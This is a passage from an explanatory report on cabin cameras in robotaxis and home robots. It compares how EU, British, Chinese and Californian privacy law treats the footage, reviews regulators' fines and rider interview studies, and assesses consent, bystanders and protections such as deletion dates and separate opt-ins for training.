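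These four principles are recommendations, but the rules on sensitive information, which includes video, sound and travel routes, are binding. A company must have a purpose that directly serves the individual, such as driving safety, navigation or intelligent driving. It must obtain separate consent, let people choose how long the consent lasts, show that it is collecting data, and make it easy to stop the collection. If someone asks for deletion, the company must delete the data within ten working days.

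On paper, China's rules on training are stricter than European law. China's general privacy law, in force since November 2021, has no equivalent of legitimate interests, so a company can't justify training by weighing its own interest in better software against the passenger's. Training a model for future riders may also not directly serve the passenger in the clip. A company could reply that the purpose is intelligent driving, which the rules expressly include. That argument is stronger for footage from the outside cameras than for training a model to spot litter on the back seat.

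The default keeps collection off unless the driver chooses otherwise. This suits an ordinary car better than a robotaxi, which has no driver. Either the account holder makes the choice, and a friend who rides has no say, or the company decides for everyone.

People outside the car can't realistically give consent. If a company needs footage of them for driving safety and wants to send it out of the car, it must anonymise the footage, for example by deleting frames that show identifiable people or masking their faces.

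Chinese rules also reflect concern about national security. They class video of a vehicle's surroundings as "important data" if it contains faces or licence plates. Companies must store this data in China and can send it abroad only after a security assessment. Waymo may send Europeans' data to the United States under an EU–US agreement on data transfers. Keeping data in China limits foreign access but not access by the Chinese police.

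There is little public evidence of how Baidu's Apollo Go or Pony.ai applies these rules in its cabins. A company that followed all of them would ask each passenger for consent before filming, probably on a screen by the seat, and would let them stop the recording during the ride. If passengers refused or stopped the recording, the company would have no video of one passenger attacking another, so Baidu and Pony.ai may well rely on safety or legal duties instead of consent.

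### Penalties so far

European regulators have fined companies over cameras in taxis and test cars, though no penalty for robotaxi cabin footage is publicly known. In 2020 Finland's regulator fined the taxi company Taksi Helsinki €72,000, partly because it had not assessed the risks before recording video and sound in its cabs. In 2022 the regulator in Lower Saxony fined Volkswagen €1.1 million over a test car that filmed traffic to train a driver-assistance system. The car lacked the required signs telling other road users about the cameras.

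The Dutch regulator fined Uber €824.99 million for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts without human review (Vimal, 2026, *Dutch regulator fines Uber €824.99m over automated driver dismissals*). This is the largest recent fine connected with ride-hailing. A robotaxi company that suspended riders because software had flagged their behaviour might face a similar complaint, though a weaker one, because riders would lose a convenience rather than an income.

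China's internet regulator fined the ride-hailing company Didi 8.026 billion yuan, about $1.2 billion, in July 2022. Among other violations, it found that Didi had excessively collected 107 million items of passengers' facial recognition data. The case involved much more than facial data, including security concerns, so it doesn't show how large a fine for misusing cabin video alone would be.

The table compares these systems with California's. "None known" means that no public case about robotaxi cabin footage has come to light.

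| | European Union | Britain | China | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Recording allowed with a lawful ground for each purpose | Same as the EU | Off unless the driver chooses otherwise (recommended) | Recording allowed; disclosure or anonymisation for data not needed for safe operation |
| Ground for training use | Consent or legitimate interests; consent if the device rule applies | Same as the EU | Separate consent in most cases | A disclosed and compatible purpose; no opt-in for passengers |
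| Audio | Lawful ground needed; national laws may also require consent | Tribunal upheld an order against constant recording in taxis | Sensitive, like video; separate consent | Everyone in a confidential conversation must consent |
| Bystanders | Same rights against the company as account holders | Same as the EU | Passengers protected; people outside anonymised before footage leaves the car | Passengers get the disclosure; residents have general privacy rights |
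| Retention | No longer than necessary; period or criteria disclosed | Same as the EU | Period or criteria disclosed; deletion within ten working days of a request | No longer than reasonably necessary; period or criteria disclosed |
| Enforcement so far | None known for robotaxis; fines over taxi and test-car cameras | None known for robotaxis; Southampton taxi case | None known for robotaxis; Didi fine included passengers' facial data | None known |

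## Does the consent hold up?

Most of these laws let a company record people who haven't consented if it has another justification. Waymo and 1X still ask customers to accept their terms, but that isn't necessarily consent to the cameras. By the European definition, the woman who booked the Waymo has consented only if she knew what the company would do with the video, agreed to each purpose, could have refused, and can still change her mind. She also can't consent for her friend.

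### What people know about the cameras

Only 5% of US adults had ridden in a driverless car by February 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (2026). Most future customers will therefore get in without experience of how the cameras work.

People who have ridden don't always know either. Deng and He (2026), in *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis*, interviewed 18 riders in China aged 19 to 29. One thought the camera was only for calls, and another wondered whether staff could look into any car at any time or only after something had gone wrong. Deng and He also took 22 rides and noticed that the introductory safety video didn't play on every trip, so a privacy notice shown the same way would miss some passengers too.

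Car owners are often no better informed. For *Normalized Surveillance in the Datafied Car*, Perry and Ammari (2026) interviewed 16 Americans who regularly drive cars with driver-assistance software, 12 of them in Teslas. Only three raised a specific privacy concern. Participants often justified the driver-facing camera by saying that the car has to see the road, but other cameras do that. Robotaxi passengers could easily make the same mistake. One participant, a privacy researcher in California, obtained a copy of the data Tesla held about her and "did not expect to see this level of detail".

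For *Privacy Perceptions in Sensor-Powered Smart Vehicle Cabins*, Li, Yu and Yang (2026) interviewed 18 people about private cars, rental cars and ride-hailing. Most weren't sure how many microphones their cars had or where the microphones were. The researchers didn't mention privacy when recruiting, so the participants probably weren't unusually worried about it.

The best evidence that riders are content comes from Wuhan, where Baidu's Apollo Go runs a large service. In *From Trial to Deployment*, Cai and Wang (2025) analysed 336 questionnaires, about 60% of them from people who had ridden in a robotaxi. About 68% agreed that robotaxis offer good privacy, and only 9% disagreed. About 65% trusted the technology to handle their data securely. But the privacy question didn't mention cameras, so some people may have meant only that no driver was listening to them. About 77% thought current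 laws and oversight were insufficient, which suggests that many didn't fully trust the operators.

Most of the riders Deng and He interviewed were indifferent to the cameras. Some thought their lives were too boring for anyone to watch, while others believed that privacy had already disappeared everywhere. Perry and Ammari call a similar attitude among car owners "digital resignation", a term from the media scholars Nora Draper and Joseph Turow for the attitude of people who would like to control their data but have concluded that they can't. Riders who tell an interviewer they don't care have given informed consent if they know what happens to the video and don't mind, but not if they have given up asking.

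Researchers know less about home robots. According to *Is it always watching?*, earlier work on social robots focused on whether people accept and trust them, and relatively little examined privacy. Some of iRobot's testers signed an agreement about images but still didn't expect strangers to look at the images.

In these interview studies, some people misunderstood basic facts, such as whether the camera records, after using the service or owning the car. The studies are all small and none included Waymo's riders, so we can't tell from them what proportion of passengers misunderstand the cameras.

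### One acceptance for several purposes

When the woman accepts Waymo's terms, she accepts a single privacy policy that covers customer support, enforcement of the rules and product improvement. Waymo gives her separate choices about less sensitive matters. She can leave the microphones off, decline surveys and stop the company sharing her data for advertising. Under Waymo's terms of service (2023), riders don't have to accept marketing messages to buy rides. Waymo offers no equivalent choice about training, although it could ask about it on the same screen.

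People judge purposes separately. Fifteen of the 18 people interviewed by Li and colleagues worried about companies using cabin data beyond its intended purpose. One interviewee was usually wary of cabin cameras but felt fine about the one in his sister's car, because she used it to watch her baby. Riders in Deng and He's study also named purposes they would accept, such as catching smokers, finding lost property and keeping passengers safe. One rider accepted improving the system as a purpose.

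That answer helps Waymo because it suggests that some riders would agree to training if the company asked. Ten of Perry and Ammari's 16 drivers also thought that companies needed the data to improve their software. But a company can't count these people's views as permission from everyone else.

Waymo's promises to Europeans also vary by purpose. Waymo says that whenever it asks for consent to use data for marketing or for running its app, it will explain why and how it will use the data, "so your consent can be informed". It makes no such promise for research and product development with camera and microphone data.

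Tesla's separate opt-ins for cabin images and sound come closer to specific consent. 1X lets NEO's owners opt out of contributing training data, so an owner who never finds the setting has not specifically agreed to contribute.

### Refusing one use and keeping the service

Suppose the woman is happy for Waymo to film her for safety but objects to its using the footage for training. Waymo doesn't offer her the ride on those terms. She probably can't cover the lens either, because the 2023 terms prohibit riders from tampering with equipment in the car. One of Li and colleagues' participants had bought a cover for the camera in his own car, but passengers don't have that option.

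In the same study, four passengers wore face masks in ride-hailing cars with cameras, three avoided sensitive subjects, and one kept a phone screen turned away from the lens. Some said this was easy on a short ride and difficult on a long one. A family with a NEO would have to take these precautions at home for as long as they owned the robot.

Waymo's defenders can argue that a rider who dislikes the cameras can take a bus or a taxi, so she is under much less pressure than an employee whose manager installs a camera. This is reasonable for many trips, but weaker for someone who chose a robotaxi to avoid sitting with a stranger. The alternatives may also have cameras. Schneier told Neuman that most Uber cars have one recording the back seat.

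In its 2020 guidelines, the EDPB rejects this reply as a defence of bundled consent. It says consent isn't freely given just because a competitor offers an equivalent service, partly because the company would then have to keep checking what its competitors offered. That passengers can take a bus instead is a good reason to let Waymo run a filmed service, but it doesn't show that a passenger who wanted the ride also wanted to supply training data.

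The friend faces a different pressure, because if she objects when the Waymo pulls up, she has to cancel the ride for both of them or make her own way to the restaurant. Three of Li and colleagues' participants had been uncomfortable with a car's sensors but rode in it anyway because the people they were with didn't mind. A cleaner who objects to a family's robot risks more. *Regulation, Power, and the Compliance Paradox* attributes domestic workers' silence about monitoring to economic dependence and fear of repercussions.

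### Changing one's mind

Because deleting a clip doesn't undo its effect on a trained model, the chance to refuse is worth less the later it comes. In April 2025, Waymo told Gizmodo that its opt-out from training was "still under development". Between September 2025 and August 2026, riders took about 12 million trips in California alone, at a rate of a million a month, with no sign that Waymo had released the setting. Releasing it now wouldn't affect video from those trips unless Waymo also agreed to remove old clips.

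Waymo promises not to reduce riders' rights under its policy without their explicit consent. But the policy doesn't include a right to refuse training, so Waymo could train many more models on cabin footage without reducing those rights.

Tesla's early-access riders are in a similar position, because a model trained on their cabin data could remain in use after the company stops collecting the data automatically.

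### The people who didn't book

The number of Waymo passengers who didn't book their own ride can be estimated from California's figures. In September 2025, according to the California State Assembly, the company was making more than a million passenger trips a month in the state and carrying 1.37 million passengers. If every trip had exactly one account holder aboard and there were a million trips, the share of passengers who hadn't booked was:

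(1.37 million − 1 million) ÷ 1.37 million = 27%

This is a maximum under those assumptions, because there were more than a million trips. With 1.1 million trips, the share falls to about 20%. Some guests had also already accepted the terms on their own Waymo accounts, which lowers the share further. Borrowed accounts raise it, because a teenager riding alone on a parent's account makes a trip with no account holder aboard. Even so, as many as 370,000 passengers a month in one state may have been in the friend's position.

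Under its 2023 terms, Waymo treats anyone who rides, including guests, as having agreed. It also makes the account holder responsible for ensuring that guests receive notice of the privacy policy and agree to the terms. The woman would have to discuss this with her friend before they got in. Few people are likely to do so, and many couldn't answer the obvious questions. One driver told Li and colleagues about a passenger who noticed a cabin camera and asked, "Are you monitoring me?" The driver didn't know, but told the passenger it wasn't a big deal and hoped that was right.

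Waymo also relies on account holders to give or obtain permission for children. Its rider rules let them bring family members under 18, and other children whose parents agree. In the Phoenix area, a teenager with an account can bring up to three guests aged 14 or over, so one 14-year-old may be responsible for getting permission from three other families. Those parents would probably think they were agreeing to a ride, and might never consider the video recording.

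In *Toys that Listen* (2017), Emily McReynolds and colleagues had children play with internet-connected toys and found that the children often didn't know other people might hear what they told the toys. A child talking to NEO could make the same mistake, and NEO also has cameras.

Adult visitors often know little more. *A Survey of User Perspectives on Security and Privacy* (2022), a review of research on home devices, describes a 30-person study in which visitors generally didn't understand where a smart home's data went. Understanding this may not be enough. Li and colleagues note in their own review that visitors may hesitate to switch off a host's sensors because it feels rude.

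Domestic workers have more to lose. Julia Bernd and colleagues interviewed 25 childcare workers in the United States for a 2022 paper on smart-home cameras. The workers' attitudes often depended on how their employer used the recordings and whether the camera was likely to make a bad working relationship worse. They were judging the family's conduct, but a humanoid robot also sends recordings to its manufacturer, whose conduct a nanny cannot observe. There seems to be no comparable study of domestic workers around humanoids, which have only just reached homes.

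People outside a robotaxi have not agreed to be recorded. In a study by Bloom and colleagues, which Li and colleagues cite, 54% of participants said they would spend more than five minutes using an online system to keep self-driving cars from collecting data that identified them. Fewer might actually do it, but the result is a reason not to treat people's silence as agreement.

### The taxi driver's mirror

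One argument for cabin cameras doesn't depend on consent. Schneier compared them to a taxi driver's mirror, arguing that some supervision is reasonable whether or not passengers agree to it. He told Neuman that Waymo has a compelling interest in protecting its vehicles and will want to know who slashed the cushions if a car comes back damaged. People can't have sex in the back of a taxi either, because the driver would tell them to stop. On this view, the cameras replace the driver's supervision.

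There is good evidence that cameras can protect people in taxis. Cammie Chaumont Menéndez and colleagues reported in 2013 that, among large American cities, the rate of taxi-driver homicides was about a third as high where cabs had cameras. Robotaxis have no driver to protect, but cameras may deter passengers from attacking one another.

Video can also help an innocent rider. Under the 2023 terms, if a passenger doesn't report damage and a later one does, Waymo may assume the earlier passenger caused it unless it finds someone else was responsible. Its fee for an unreported mess starts at $100. The video may be the only evidence in the rider's favour. A ride-hailing driver in Li and colleagues' study avoided a penalty after a passenger's complaint because he had an audio recording of the trip.

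Raicu, the internet ethicist, doubts that passengers feel supervised. She told Neuman that being in a car without another person "makes you think it's private" and that the recording devices aren't obvious. Deng and He's interviews partly support her. Riders treated robotaxis as semi-private and felt freer to do personal things than they would with a driver present, though they also remembered the cameras and adjusted their behaviour. A small ceiling camera is still easier to forget than a driver who can see passengers in the mirror.

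Acquisti thinks riders are probably never told everything the company will do with the video. That problem doesn't arise with a mirror, because there is no later use to explain.

Schneier's comparison is therefore a fair defence of staff looking into a car when something seems wrong, as they did in San Mateo, but a poor defence of recording, since a mirror keeps no record. Schneier's example of the cushions depends on someone being able to "look at the tape". For damage, though, a recording is useful only briefly, because Waymo can inspect the cabin when the ride ends and will usually know then whether it needs the video.

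The comparison with a taxi driver doesn't extend to training on the recordings. If a driver filmed the back seat and used the videos to develop a product, passengers would want a better explanation than the need to monitor them. A company can argue separately for training, for instance that it makes cars safer, but it has to do so openly.

### Arrangements that don't depend on agreement

Some protections work even when nobody has read the privacy policy. A company could record only when something happens, delete footage on a fixed date, ask separately before training AI on recordings, show people when a camera is on, and use safety footage only for safety. *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline* (2024) reports little research on privacy solutions inside vehicles, such as ways to opt out, so the evidence for these measures comes mostly from existing products and from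 research on other devices.

Waymo already records sound only when something triggers it, and it has provided millions of trips that way, so a robotaxi service doesn't need to record sound continuously. Video is harder to limit this way because some complaints arrive late, so the company would have to keep each ride's video for a while before deleting it.

Operators haven't published figures on how many assaults or damage claims such a system would miss. Triggers also limit only what a company keeps, because software would still have to monitor every passenger to detect a problem. The software would sometimes be wrong, as happened with Waymo's age checks on adults.

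A fixed deletion date protects the friend as well as the woman who booked, and neither has to do anything. It also addresses leaks, the worry Deng and He heard most clearly, because nobody can steal or misuse a video that no longer exists. One rider thought cabin data should ideally not be stored at all. There is little direct evidence on fixed deletion dates, because no robotaxi operator has published a retention period in days whose effects anyone could study.

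The deletion date has to cover copies in training sets and at labelling firms, or it will do little to stop companies from repurposing recordings. Someone outside the company also has to check that the recordings were deleted, since users can't see what a company has kept, as the Everalbum case showed.

**A separate opt-in for training.** Tesla's example shows that a robotaxi company can ask for separate permission to use recordings for training. Answers in the two interview studies suggest that a company that asked would still get some footage, though volunteers may not be typical of all riders. But the account holder's consent doesn't cover anyone else who is recorded.

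A company could solve most of this by training only on trips that the consenting account holder took alone, which seat sensors could identify. By the California figures, there were at most 370,000 guests on a million or more trips, so if the account holder was always aboard, at least 63% of trips had a single passenger. A model might need footage of several people together to spot a fifth passenger, and paid volunteers could provide it.

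**Visible signals.** Tesla's on-screen symbols and NEO's coloured ear lights signal recording to everyone present, including people who have never seen a privacy policy. But small lights are easy to miss. In a 2015 study of laptop webcams by Rebecca Portnoff and colleagues, 45% of participants noticed the indicator light while working on the computer, and only 5% while doing a task on paper in front of it. A larger on-screen warning raised those figures to 93% and 59%. Passengers looking at their phones are probably more like the participants working on paper.

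A light is also useless to a blind passenger. *I was Confused by It; It was Confused by Me* (2022), a study of people with visual impairments around service robots, calls for accessible ways to convey what a robot's sensors are doing. A short spoken announcement at the start of each ride would reach blind passengers and most people looking at their phones. In a home, the robot could announce when a remote operator connects. But even clear announcements only inform people, and the cleaner who hears one still has to decide whether to risk complaining.

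**Limits on secondary use.** A rule that footage recorded for safety may be used only for safety would address the worry shared by 15 of the 18 participants in Li and colleagues' study. The EU's closed-loop requirement for attention cameras already does something similar for drivers, and drivers seem to like the idea. In *Evaluating Driver Perceptions of Integrated Safety Monitoring Systems* (2025), a survey about detecting drunk and distracted driving, most respondents preferred to have data processed in the car rather than in the cloud, and they wanted anonymity either way.

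This limit is the hardest for a passenger to check, because she can see whether a light is on but not whether an engineer has copied last month's video into a training set. An auditor could check by comparing the company's training records with its support archive. The FTC's case against Ring shows why someone should do this audit.

Deletion dates and limits on use give the most protection to people who never agreed to be recorded, because these rules put the duty on the company. In homes, they don't cover clips on the family's own phones, so a visitor still depends on the owner's willingness to tell her about the robot and turn it off.
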